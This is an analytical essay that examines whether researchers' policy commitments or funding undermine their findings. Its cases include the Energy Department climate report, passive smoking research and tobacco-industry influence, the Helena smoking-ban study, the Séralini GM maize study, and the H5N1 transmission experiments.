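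In September 2025 more than 85 climate scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a joint review of over 400 pages. They objected that the report cited the literature selectively, misdescribed some of it, picked convenient data and often lacked proper statistics. Some of the complaints came from researchers whose work the report had used. Zeke Hausfather said it had taken one chart from his paper on old climate models and ignored the paper's main finding, that the models had predicted warming well. These objections concern the report's content, so anyone with the papers can check them without knowing who appointed its writers.

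The selection of authors probably contributed to such errors. A literature review involves thousands of small choices about what to cite, and readers can't rerun those choices as they could a climate model. The usual safeguard is to include people who disagree, but Wright's group did not include any.

### The ruling, and the final repeal

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This 1972 law requires groups that advise the government to hold public meetings and include balanced viewpoints (S&P Global, *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal*, 2025). The government first argued that an exception covered the Energy Department's climate working group, but the court rejected this in September. By December the Justice Department had stopped contesting the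 claim, and the judge ordered the Energy Department to hand over the group's records (Clark, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, 2025).

On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young declared that the Act had applied to the group. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), a statement by the winning side, quotes his judgment that the violations were "established as a matter of law". Climate Litigation Database's case summary, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, covers the limits of the victory more fully. Young held that disclosure of the records had remedied the plaintiffs' injury, and he dismissed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. Unlike the judge who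 examined the EPA's report on passive smoking in 1998, Young did not rule on the science.

The EPA had used the report when it proposed in July 2025 to repeal the "endangerment finding", its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. It completed the repeal in February 2026, apparently without relying on the report. The best evidence for this comes from the repeal's opponents, who had a strong incentive to link the two. In a court motion of July 29, 2026, some 20 states and many cities and environmental groups wrote that the final rule "purported to eschew reliance" on the report. They added that the EPA had replaced it with a new analysis, based on previously undisclosed data and methods, to show that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. The blogger Francis Menton, who supports the repeal, reproduces the passage (Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit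 Endangerment Finding Litigation*). By writing "purported", the opponents expressed doubt, but they did not claim that the rule openly relied on the report.

The EPA may have dropped the report because of the rebuttals, because of the lawsuit, or because it expected judges to ask about both. Within seven months the report was no longer in official use, and the policy it was meant to support went ahead without it.

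### One standard or two

The most serious test of climate attribution research came in July 2026, when the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a review of the field. The review concluded that the methods had advanced considerably and that confidence in attributing some types of event had grown. It mentioned lawsuits as one use of the research but did not endorse that use. "We don't advocate for any particular application," the panel's chair, James Hurrell, told Harvey and Hiar for *National Academies finds growing evidence linking climate change to disasters* (2026).

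Opponents began attacking the panel's motives before it published its report. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) found that Argus Insight, an opposition research firm founded by former Trump aides and a former reporter, had sent at least nine records requests to universities where panel members worked. Two of the 15 members left under the scrutiny. After publication, *High-Profile Report Linking Extreme Weather to Human-Caused Climate Change* (Catenacci, 2026) reported that the acknowledgements named a lawyer who was suing oil companies, along with researchers paid by funders of such suits. This would justify a closer look at any passage on litigation, but an acknowledgement shows only that someone had contact with the panel, not that they shaped its findings.

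Much of this resembles what environmental organizations did to Wright's group. Both sides sought private emails, and both cited how a panel was assembled as a reason to doubt its conclusions. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the composition and secrecy of Wright's group, then complained in its *New National Academy of Sciences Climate Attribution Report* (2026) of attacks on the Academies' report and its contributors. Its position is defensible because the procedures differed. Wright's group had ignored the rules that applied to it. The Academies' panels may deliberate in private, but a separate section of the same Act requires them to name their members and disclose conflicts of interest, and outside experts reviewed the report before its release.

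Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general made a less defensible objection, to a new chapter on climate science in a reference manual for judges. *The right's new target*, in The Climate Record, a newsletter sympathetic to climate lawsuits, describes their two complaints, that the chapter was biased and that it omitted the Energy Department's report. They can't consistently reject a text because its authors lean one way and ask it to include a report by five people whom a cabinet member chose for leaning the other way. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US courts, still withdrew the chapter in February 2026 in response to the complaint. Menton replied to the court's ruling on secrecy that the report's five authors were among the top people in their field. That doesn't answer the ruling, because eminent scientists can break a law on open meetings, and it doesn't distinguish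 them from the Academies' panel, which also had eminent members.

The Energy Department's report and event attribution research both had a policy aim, which justified extra scrutiny, but the report fared worse under the same tests. Scrutiny of the report revealed an unlawful procedure and many specific errors. Event attribution has real weaknesses, mainly in how researchers choose and define events and in how far they can trust models of storms and floods. Those weaknesses have not undermined the finding that warming makes heatwaves more likely, which critics such as Pielke do not dispute as a trend.

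Even so, the pressure on attribution has continued. In July 2026 President Trump called for an investigation of the Academies. The next month James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents from them about possible bias and conflicts of interest in their climate work, in a letter quoted in Watts Up With That?'s *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents* (2026). The Sabin Center's *The Role of Attribution Science in Climate Litigation* notes that no court anywhere has yet imposed financial liability for climate harm.

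The most important pending cases may be decided on legal questions rather than on the science. On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court heard Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy argue that it should end a lawsuit brought by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, over the costs of climate change. Some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broader constitutional arguments (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar suits proceed (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The justices must decide whether federal law allows such claims. If it does, trial judges will have to decide which attribution studies a jury may hear. In the challenge to the endangerment repeal, the appeals court in Washington had not set a schedule for arguments on the merits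 by mid-August, six months after the first petitions.

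## Passive smoking: a risk assessment accused of deciding first

In January 1993 the EPA declared that breathing other people's tobacco smoke causes lung cancer. Five years later a federal judge ruled that the agency had committed to that conclusion before doing the research. An appeals court threw out the ruling without deciding whether the judge was right about the science, and later studies have supported the EPA's conclusion. The case therefore tests the common warning that people may dismiss a sound result if the researchers seem to have decided on it in advance.

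### Three thousand deaths a year

In *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, the EPA put second-hand smoke in Group A, its category for substances known to cause cancer in humans. Part of its argument was that smoking causes lung cancer even at low doses, second-hand smoke contains many of the same carcinogens, and nonsmokers absorb it. The agency considered this sufficient by itself for the Group A label.

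It also had 30 studies from eight countries, which mostly compared smokers' wives with nonsmokers' wives among women who had never smoked. In 24 of the 30, the smokers' wives had more lung cancer. All 17 studies that recorded how heavily the husbands smoked found a raised risk among the most exposed wives.

Pooling the 11 American studies gave a relative risk of 1.19, meaning that smokers' wives were 19% more likely to develop lung cancer. The EPA had already lowered this figure to allow for women who had smoked but said they never had. To calculate deaths from it, the agency had to assume that the result also applied to men and former smokers, and to estimate how much smoke people breathed outside the home. It arrived at about 3,000 deaths a year among American nonsmokers, only 800 of them from a spouse's smoke. When it varied the two most uncertain inputs, the total ranged from 400 to 7,000,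 though it thought both extremes unlikely.

The claim that second-hand smoke can cause lung cancer was thus better supported than the claim that it kills 3,000 Americans a year, but supporters of smoking bans tended to quote the number. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The Smoking Gun in a Key Health Issue* (1993) gave the 3,000 deaths as a fact and said the report should remove "any lingering doubts" about statewide bans. A risk assessment can't remove all doubts about a ban, because the case for one also depends on its costs and on how much weight people give to smokers' freedom.

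### The 90% confidence interval

Any estimate from a limited number of cases could be too high or too low by chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. A 90% interval is narrower and misses the true value twice as often. For a relative risk, readers usually check whether the interval includes 1, the value that means the groups have the same risk.

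The EPA reported a 90% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.35. Medical researchers more often use 95%, and critics accused the agency of narrowing the interval to get the answer it wanted. The EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994) replied that the agency had only needed to test whether second-hand smoke raises the risk, since nobody expected it to protect against cancer. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so its lower end matches a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. The agency had also used 90% intervals for radon and dioxin.

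Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* recounts critics' charge that the EPA switched from 95% to 90% confidence intervals without explanation. The EPA said it had used one-sided tests in both public drafts. Both statements could be true, because the EPA could have used one-sided tests in a draft and still printed 95% intervals.

The choice of interval mattered less than either side's rhetoric suggests. The EPA's published figures imply a 95% interval of about 1.01 to 1.38, which still just excludes 1. The narrower interval made the American result look more secure than it was, but it did not turn a negative finding into a positive one. The agency could easily have shown this by printing both intervals.

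A more serious problem is that confidence intervals only account for chance. An excess of 19% is small enough to come from other sources of error, such as worse diets among smokers' wives. The EPA calculated that chance would produce so many significant results among 30 studies less than one time in 10,000, but this assumes that researchers also published their negative studies. The best reply to both worries is that risk rose with exposure, and did so in countries with very different diets.

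### The 1998 ruling and the appeal

Cigarette companies and tobacco growers sued the EPA in June 1993. The agency had produced its report under a 1986 law, the Radon Gas and Indoor Air Quality Research Act, which let it study indoor air but not regulate it. The law also required an advisory group that included industry representatives, but the EPA had instead consulted its Science Advisory Board. This panel of outside scientists reviewed two drafts and, according to the agency, unanimously endorsed the conclusions.

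In July 1998 Judge William Osteen struck down the first six chapters of the EPA's risk assessment, which contained the lung cancer findings, but left the chapters on children's illnesses in place. According to ELR's summary, *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998), he found that the agency had "publicly committed to a conclusion before research had begun" and then adjusted its procedures to support it. He also saw evidence that it had "cherry picked" its data by leaving out nearly half of the available studies.

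Osteen was right that the EPA never set up the group the law described. The complaint about data was weaker, because the EPA had explained in its report that it set aside most studies of smoke at work or in childhood because the studies of wives were more numerous and easier to compare. Osteen also held that the EPA's usual method would not have given a statistically significant result, but that is hard to reconcile with the 95% interval implied by the published figures.

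The charge of prejudgment is harder to assess. In 1986 the Surgeon General and the National Research Council each concluded that passive smoking can cause lung cancer, so the EPA had good reason to expect the same answer. The EPA also lowered its estimate during the review, from about 3,800 deaths a year in the 1990 draft to 3,000 in the final report. But when an agency publicly commits itself to a position, outsiders can't easily tell whether its review could have come out differently.

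In December 2002 the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the ruling. It held in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002) that courts had no jurisdiction over the report because the report was not legally binding. The judges reasoned that if courts could review it merely because it influenced people, they would have to review almost anything an agency published. They expressly left the other questions undecided, though they called the exclusion of any meaningful industry representative "unexplained".

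The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group, nevertheless titled its statement *Federal Court Ruling Upholding EPA*. The appeals court had neither upheld the EPA's science nor endorsed Osteen's criticism of it.

### Whether the procedure hurt the conclusion

Later evidence mostly supported the EPA's estimate. A pooled analysis of 40 studies published up to 1999 found that women whose husbands smoked had a 20% higher risk of lung cancer, with a 95% interval of 12% to 29%. That is almost the same as the EPA's figure, with much less uncertainty. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency published its finding that second-hand smoke causes cancer in humans.

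Some researchers continued to disagree. Lee (1998), in *Passive smoking and lung cancer*, disputed another pooled estimate, of a 26% excess, and declared that he consulted for the tobacco industry. In 2003 James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published a partly industry-funded study of Californians in the *BMJ* that found no increase in lung cancer among smokers' wives. The relative risk was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.37, so the study could not rule out a 20% increase and did little to contradict the pooled result.

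It is harder to show that the EPA's procedure hurt its conclusion. For more than four years, opponents could say that a federal judge had struck down the cancer findings. But the industry had accused the EPA of ignoring contrary evidence on the day the report came out (Los Angeles Times, 1993), and by 1994 it was alleging a predetermined conclusion, so the ruling gave authority to an attack that was already under way. The attack did not stop the policy, either. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which campaigns for smoking bans, credits the report in *Health Effects of Passive Smoking* with setting off a wave of local and state laws.

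The warning therefore holds only in part. The agency's conduct gave its opponents their best legal argument. The agency could have removed much of that argument by giving industry a seat on an advisory group, but its opponents would probably have attacked it anyway.

### The "sound science" campaign

Tobacco companies had been preparing that attack for years. In the 1980s they set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded studies. According to *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, the center existed to mislead the public about passive smoking. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes how Philip Morris also planned regional teams of "independent" experts supervised by American lawyers.

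Philip Morris's most ambitious effort targeted the standards for judging research. Its public relations firms helped create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which UCSF (2001) says was designed to look like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers. Philip Morris hid its role and recruited other industries. In one strategy document, the company argued that the issue of passive smoking alone would not be enough to discredit the EPA, and that it needed to bring together all of the agency's enemies. The coalition could then present the EPA's report as another case of officials bending science to justify regulation.

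In Europe, the company promoted a set of rules called "Good Epidemiology Practices". According to *The Science for Profit Model*, one part of the campaign called for rejecting any evidence that showed less than a doubling of risk. Such a rule has a reasonable basis, since hidden errors can more easily produce a small excess than a large one. A doubling also matches the courts' more-likely-than-not test, as in the flood study. But public health officials need to know how many people a hazard harms in total, and a 20% increase in risk can harm many people if millions are exposed. The threshold would have excluded the evidence on passive smoking, which showed relative risks of about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, no matter how many careful studies agreed.

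Landman and Glantz (2009) say that Philip Morris, with help from a congressman, also delayed the EPA's assessment by two and a half years through a "sand in the gears" strategy. Some of that time went to ordinary scientific review, since the advisory board asked for changes to the first draft, so the company may not have caused the whole delay.

*Print media coverage of research on passive smoking* (1999), co-written by Lisa Bero of the University of California, San Francisco, examined 272 newspaper and magazine articles and found that 62% called the research controversial. About half of the newspaper articles quoted a tobacco industry representative. Yet only 15 of the 121 studies the articles cited came from industry-sponsored projects or publications. The industry seems to have influenced the coverage more through its spokespeople than through its research.

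Much of this history comes from Stanton Glantz, a professor at the same university who has campaigned for smoking bans since the late 1970s. He co-wrote the article on the delay and *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* (2001), the main account of the industry's campaign. Readers who suspect him of choosing the most damaging documents can check his quotations against the companies' files, which are now in public archives. A federal court also examined the industry's conduct separately and found a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public".

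### Who wrote the reviews that found no harm

The clearest measurement of the industry's influence comes from reviews of other people's studies. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine of them (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 29 of those 39.

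BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* adds that those 29 made up 94% of the industry-affiliated reviews, which implies 31 in total. Of the other 75 reviews, 10 (13%) found no harm. Industry-affiliated reviews were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm.

Barnes and Bero reported a much larger number, an odds ratio of 88.4. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for affiliated reviews and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the others. The ratio of the two is about 94, and the published figure is slightly lower because Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review. The estimate is very imprecise because only two affiliated reviews found harm, but even the low end of its 95% interval, which runs from 16.4 to 476.5, is a very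 strong association.

The association doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies could have hired scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, a reader learns almost nothing about passive smoking from one more affiliated review, since nearly all of them found no harm. Few readers could have taken this into account, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

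In at least one case the influence was more direct. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, which Glantz also co-wrote, used company documents to show how a review funded by Philip Morris changed. The first draft called exposure to second-hand smoke after birth an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. After company executives commented on the draft, the published version said the effect of such exposure was less well established.

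### Forty heart attacks, then twenty-four

Public health advocates have also promoted results their evidence could not support. In June 2002 the small city of Helena, Montana, banned smoking in workplaces and public places, and opponents got a court to suspend it six months later. Two local doctors who had supported the ban, Richard Sargent and Robert Shepard, worked with Glantz to count heart attack admissions at the local hospital. In April 2003 they told a cardiology conference that admissions had fallen by nearly 60%.

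When the study appeared in the *BMJ* in 2004, the reported fall in heart attack admissions was 40%. The hospital admitted 24 Helena residents with heart attacks during the six months of the ban, compared with an average of 40 in the same months of other years. Admissions from outside the city did not fall, and Helena's own admissions rose again after the ban ended, which made the result more persuasive than a before-and-after comparison alone.

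But the numbers were tiny. The 95% interval for the drop ran from 0.3 to 31.7 admissions, so the data were compatible with a fall of between 1% and 79%. The size of the fall was also hard to explain. If second-hand smoke raises the risk of heart disease by 30%, ending all exposure in a city where every nonsmoker had been exposed would cut nonsmokers' heart attacks by about 23%. Some smokers may have quit or cut down because of the ban, but that would have had to account for much of the difference.

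Selection was another problem. Many towns banned smoking, and researchers were more likely to write up a town where heart attacks had plunged. Even if bans had no effect, a few towns would show a large fall by chance. Writing up those towns could distort the published evidence in the same way as trying many analyses and reporting the most striking, even if the Helena researchers tried only one.

Larger studies found much smaller effects, or none. In 2008, Jill Pell and colleagues reported that admissions to nine Scottish hospitals fell by 17% after Scotland's ban. In 2010, Michelle Sims and colleagues reported a fall of 2.4% across England, or about 1,200 fewer emergency admissions in the first year. Many English workplaces were already smoke-free, so that figure may understate what a ban can do. In 2011, Kanaka Shetty and colleagues reported no significant short-term fall in US hospital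 and death records. When they simulated small studies by comparing local areas, large increases after a ban were as common as large decreases.

A committee of the US Institute of Medicine had reviewed the evidence in 2009, before the English and final American results appeared. It concluded that bans do reduce heart attacks but declined to say by how much, because the published estimates ranged from 6% to 47%. The committee was right to separate whether bans work from how well they work. The Helena study may have been correct that bans reduce heart attacks, but its 40% figure was a very poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

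### A retraction in 2020

In June 2019 Dharma Bhatta and Glantz reported in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* that, in a large US survey, adults who used e-cigarettes every day had more than twice the odds of having had a heart attack. Glantz presented the result as further evidence that e-cigarettes cause heart attacks.

The tobacco researcher Brad Rodu, whose university work the tobacco industry has funded, checked the same survey. He found that most of the 38 current e-cigarette users who reported a heart attack had suffered it before they started vaping, so e-cigarettes could not have caused those heart attacks. Some smokers may have taken up vaping because a heart attack frightened them into trying to quit.

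The journal retracted the paper in February 2020. Its editors explained that reviewers had asked before publication whether the heart attacks came before or after the vaping, and that the journal had accepted the paper without checking that the requested analysis had been done. The editors asked for it again after publication. Bhatta and Glantz agreed but missed the deadline, saying they no longer had access to the necessary data, and the editors said they were "concerned that the study conclusion is unreliable". They did not accuse Bhatta and Glantz of fabricating anything. Glantz objected that the paper had dealt with the problem in a separate analysis of heart attacks from 2007 onwards, and said the journal had given in to pressure from e-cigarette interests. That analysis could not show which came first, because a person could have had a heart attack in 2008 and started vaping in 2012.

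Rodu's funding justified checking his claim, but not rejecting it once the editors could see that the order of events mattered.

### Comparing money with commitment

In *Warning*, Phillips (2007) argued that anti-smoking activists were damaging epidemiology. He was introducing papers invited by a journal on threats to the field from organised political interests. The journal expected complaints about industry and government, but every submission was about anti-tobacco activists. It published two, one by Enstrom and one by Michael Siegel, who supported smoking bans but thought campaigners were exaggerating the danger of brief exposure. Phillips added an account of his own experience. Three such accounts can show that pressure exists, but not how common it is or how often it changes results.

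The two influences appear to work differently. Tobacco companies could choose whom to pay, have lawyers supervise the work and press for changes to a draft. This produced a reporting bias, because the companies' interests shaped what reached the public. In the Helena and e-cigarette papers, the authors seem to have believed their results. Their mistake looks more like knowledge bias, since they too readily accepted findings that fitted their existing beliefs.

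The mistakes were also of different kinds. Industry-affiliated reviewers mostly denied a real harm, while the Helena team probably exaggerated a real benefit. The exaggeration would be by a factor of about two if the Scottish estimate is right, and about 17 if the English one is. The e-cigarette paper fits this pattern less well, because its data could not show that the harm existed.

On the available evidence, industry money had the stronger and more consistent effect. But Barnes and Bero recorded authors' ties to industry, not to campaigns, so their study has no matching figure for advocates. Some scientists outside the industry did dissent, since 13% of unaffiliated reviews found no harm. That figure doesn't show how much commitment influenced the rest, because most unbiased reviewers would also have found harm if the harm was real.

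The influence of money was also harder to detect. Rodu found the flaw in the e-cigarette paper within weeks because other researchers could use the same survey, but much of the tobacco companies' influence stayed hidden until lawsuits forced them to release their files.

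## Two biosafety demonstrations: modified maize and bird flu

In September 2012 a French team reported that rats eating a genetically modified (GM) maize developed more tumours and died earlier, and called for stricter safety tests. A year earlier, two laboratories had made a deadly bird flu virus spread between mammals, and their heads later opposed the restrictions that followed. If wanting regulation makes a warning less credible, people should have doubted the maize study more than the flu experiments. Specialists did doubt it more, but mainly because it used too few rats.

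### Ten rats to a group

In *Long term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide*, Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2012) studied NK603, a maize that the US company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The team, led by Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, divided 200 Sprague-Dawley rats into ten groups, each with ten males and ten females, and followed them for two years, almost a rat's lifespan. Six groups ate the maize, in one of three amounts, from crops grown with or without Roundup. Three groups drank water containing Roundup, and a control group got neither. The team reported that treated females died two to three times as often as control females, and that treated males had up to four times as many large tumours as control males.

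Companies usually tested GM food on rats for only 90 days, so a longer study was a reasonable idea. But it needed larger groups, because old rats develop tumours and die whatever they eat. *Nature* reported that international guidelines call for at least 20 rats of each sex per group in a two-year toxicity study, and at least 50 in a cancer study. If fewer than half the rats are likely to survive two years, the minimum rises to 65. According to the supplier, only a third of male Sprague-Dawley rats and fewer than half of females live that long.

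Suppose half of all females of this strain develop a tumour within two years, whatever they eat. A control group of ten will then contain three or fewer rats with tumours about 17% of the time, which will make all the treated groups look worse by comparison. There is also about a 40% chance that at least one of the nine treated groups will contain eight or more rats with tumours. The claim about males was especially weak because the control males had only one large tumour, so "up to four times" compared about four tumours in the worst group with one.

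In the research on passive smoking, the risk rose with exposure, which made chance a less likely explanation. Séralini's results showed no such trend, and the females that drank the most dilute Roundup had the most mammary tumours. The team suggested that the weedkiller disrupts hormones and that its effect levels off at low doses. That is possible, but chance could also have produced these irregular results.

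### An embargo with a penalty

Journalists often receive a paper a few days early if they agree to publish nothing before a set date, and they normally use the time to consult other scientists. For this study, selected journalists had to sign an agreement not to show the paper to anyone. *Nature*, which saw the agreement, reported that a journalist whose leak put the study's release in question could owe the cost of the research, "several million euros". Times Higher Education's *Shock troops check 'poor' GM study* reported that a British charity, the Sustainable Food Trust, handled press relations. The charity said the terms came from CRIIGEN, the French group that had collaborated on the study and campaigned for more scrutiny of GM crops. The paper came out alongside a film and either one or two books, depending on the account.

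RealClimate (2012), a blog by climate scientists, called the agreement "appalling". The ethics committee of France's national research centre said the publicity campaign was inappropriate for a serious scientific debate. The agreement shut out even scientists with no tie to the industry, though a team might have wanted some secrecy if it expected Monsanto to attack early. Readers had good reason to discount the first day's coverage because nobody outside the team had been able to point out the size of the groups.

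Séralini had also long been a favourite of the media because of his frequent warnings about GM crops and pesticides, according to the French scholarly article *Gilles-Éric Séralini ou la transgression des médiations « traditionnelles » du savoir*. This history could justify a suspicion of knowledge bias, but critics didn't need that suspicion to find the problems with the study.

### Verdicts, retraction and republication

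The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, rejected the study's conclusions in October 2012 and again in November. EFSA's *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data* reports that expert bodies in six EU countries agreed that the data did not support the conclusions. It also notes that Séralini and his co-authors had acknowledged, in a published reply to critics, that their groups were too small to support conclusions about cancer and mortality.

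Even Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, wrote that the experiment lacked the statistical power to support all its claims about toxicity and mortality. That concession carries more weight than the same criticism from a seed company. According to GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM food, the group still complained that EFSA had never held Monsanto's study to the same standard, and that at least two national agencies had called for further research and a review of the guidelines.

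The journal's editor, A. Wallace Hayes, examined the raw data and retracted the paper in November 2013. He found no fraud, but judged the results inconclusive. In June 2014 another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study with its raw data and an editor's note that republication implied no judgement on the content. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) again reported a two- to threefold rise in female deaths, although the team had already accepted that its groups were too small to settle the question.

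### The authors' reply

Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues defended the size of the groups in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* (2014). They said they had designed a study of general toxicity, not of cancer, and that Monsanto had used the same strain and taken blood and urine from the same number of rats per group. This is a fair defence of their blood and urine tests, but not of the findings on tumours and deaths, which Séralini had promoted as the main result.

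Their objection to the retraction was stronger. The journal belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines allow retraction for misconduct or serious error. Hayes had found no misconduct, and many published papers are inconclusive. He also knew the strain and the group sizes when he accepted the paper. A correction stating that the data could not support claims about tumours would have addressed the scientific problem and given the team less reason to allege censorship.

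The team also accused its critics of hiding ties to industry. Richard Goodman, who had worked for Monsanto for seven years, complained to the journal about the study and then joined its editorial board in early 2013. Paul Christou, who was lead author on one of the harshest critiques, had not declared that he was an inventor on GM crop patents, most of which Monsanto owned. Both were legitimate grounds for complaint, and Goodman's appointment made it harder to trust the journal's handling of the dispute. But anyone can check the number of rats against the guidelines without trusting either man.

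The best argument from Séralini and colleagues was that if ten rats per group are too few to show harm, they are also too few to show safety. A small 90-day trial can easily miss a moderate effect, so it offers only limited reassurance. But EFSA also had evidence from comparing the composition of GM and ordinary maize, and the limits of the safety trials did not make Séralini's weak evidence of harm any stronger.

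Séralini at first refused to give EFSA his data until it published everything behind its approval of the maize. EFSA later released Monsanto's data on NK603, but Séralini and colleagues said the format made the data hard to analyse. His demand was reasonable, but withholding his own data gave critics another reason to suspect him of selective reporting.

### A ban that outlasted the paper

Politicians reacted before the regulators had finished their reviews. The French government ordered an inquiry, and politicians elsewhere in Europe called for tighter rules or bans. In November 2012 Kenya's cabinet banned imports of GM food, and the health minister cited the study. In 2013 a committee of the Oregon state legislature filed the paper among its documents.

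Kenya's ban outlasted the retraction by almost nine years. President William Ruto's cabinet lifted it in October 2022, during a severe drought, and opponents then challenged that decision in court. Kenyans had argued about GM crops for years, so the study may have helped the government justify the ban more than it prompted it. Even so, this is a clear case of amplification, because the paper remained politically useful after most specialists had rejected it. The photographs probably helped. They showed treated rats with enormous tumours but left out the control rats, some of which also had tumours.

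European and French authorities funded three further research programmes, GRACE, G-TwYST and GMO90+ (Seed World, *European and French Studies Disprove Seralini’s GM Maize Claims*). G-TwYST came closest to repeating Séralini's study. It ran two 90-day trials and a two-year study of toxicity and cancer between 2014 and 2018, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. In the two-year study, rats ate a diet containing 11% or 33% NK603 maize. The researchers found no effects that they attributed to the maize, with or without Roundup. NEPAD (2018), a briefing from the African Union's development agency, reported that all three programmes had found no adverse effects and that the researchers saw no need to require long feeding studies routinely.

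This reassurance was expensive. The EU paid G-TwYST's coordinator, a veterinary university in Hanover, €375,855, according to CORDIS. If the eight other participants received similar amounts, the EU's share was about €3.4 million. That public money paid for larger groups of rats than Séralini had used. He later acknowledged that his study would have needed at least 50 rats per group, which would have made it much more expensive.

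Some critics of GM crops accepted the result. In *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603* (2018), Testbiotech agreed that the rats showed no clear signs of harm, but noted that G-TwYST had not exactly repeated Séralini's study because it used a different strain and design. GMWatch (2019) objected that males eating the most sprayed maize had died significantly more often than the controls, and that the paper's abstract did not mention this. Given the history of the dispute, it should have. But the study tested two doses, each with and without Roundup, in both sexes, which makes eight comparisons with the controls. If the maize has no effect and the comparisons are independent, eight tests at the usual 5% level will produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. Séralini's critics had made the same argument against his study.

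### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and some scientists doubted that it ever would. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately produced forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The experiments were meant to support an existence claim, that H5N1 in nature could become a pandemic threat.

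At first Fouchier called the virus "one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University who quoted him on the blog virology.ws. Paul Keim, who chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, said he could not think of a scarier organism. Racaniello blamed scientists themselves for the hype. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The next month, leading flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day halt in such experiments, but it lasted a year.

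Fouchier soon qualified his claims about the danger. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012) that he said the virus was not highly lethal when ferrets caught it from coughs and sneezes. It was lethal when researchers put high doses directly into the animals' lungs. Fouchier blamed the media for exaggerating and said he had not felt free to discuss details while the journal and the board were reviewing the paper. The review explains why he did not correct errors about the details sooner, but not why he had used such alarming language himself.

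His two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other. Mild illness in ferrets doesn't guarantee mild illness in people, and a virus can be very dangerous without killing most of those it infects. If a new flu had infected a third of the world's seven billion people in 2012 and killed 1% of those infected, about 23 million would have died. Fouchier also questioned the 60% figure, because doctors probably miss many mild cases. His doubt about the rate was sensible, and it didn't affect the claim that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals.

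The board reversed itself in March 2012, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. NSABB (2012) explained that the scientists had presented unpublished data and clarified key points at a World Health Organization meeting in February, then revised their papers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, said the board had also heard from more flu experts. Michael Osterholm, a board member and the director of CIDRAP, complained that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication.

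### Did opposing the rules make the danger believable?

Perhaps people readily believed in the danger because the scientists who reported it did not want the restrictions it led to. Such a warning resembles a costly signal. Nobody could plausibly accuse Fouchier or Kawaoka of inventing a pandemic threat to get stricter rules, whereas Séralini openly wanted stricter testing.

But Fouchier first presented the virus at a conference in September 2011 and made his most alarming remark that autumn, before the board recommended withholding anything. At that stage he had a reason to stress the danger, because a more dangerous virus made the research look more important, and he had a reason to play it down once the board threatened to limit publication. Critics noticed the change and accused him of making one set of claims to attract interest and another to calm fears.

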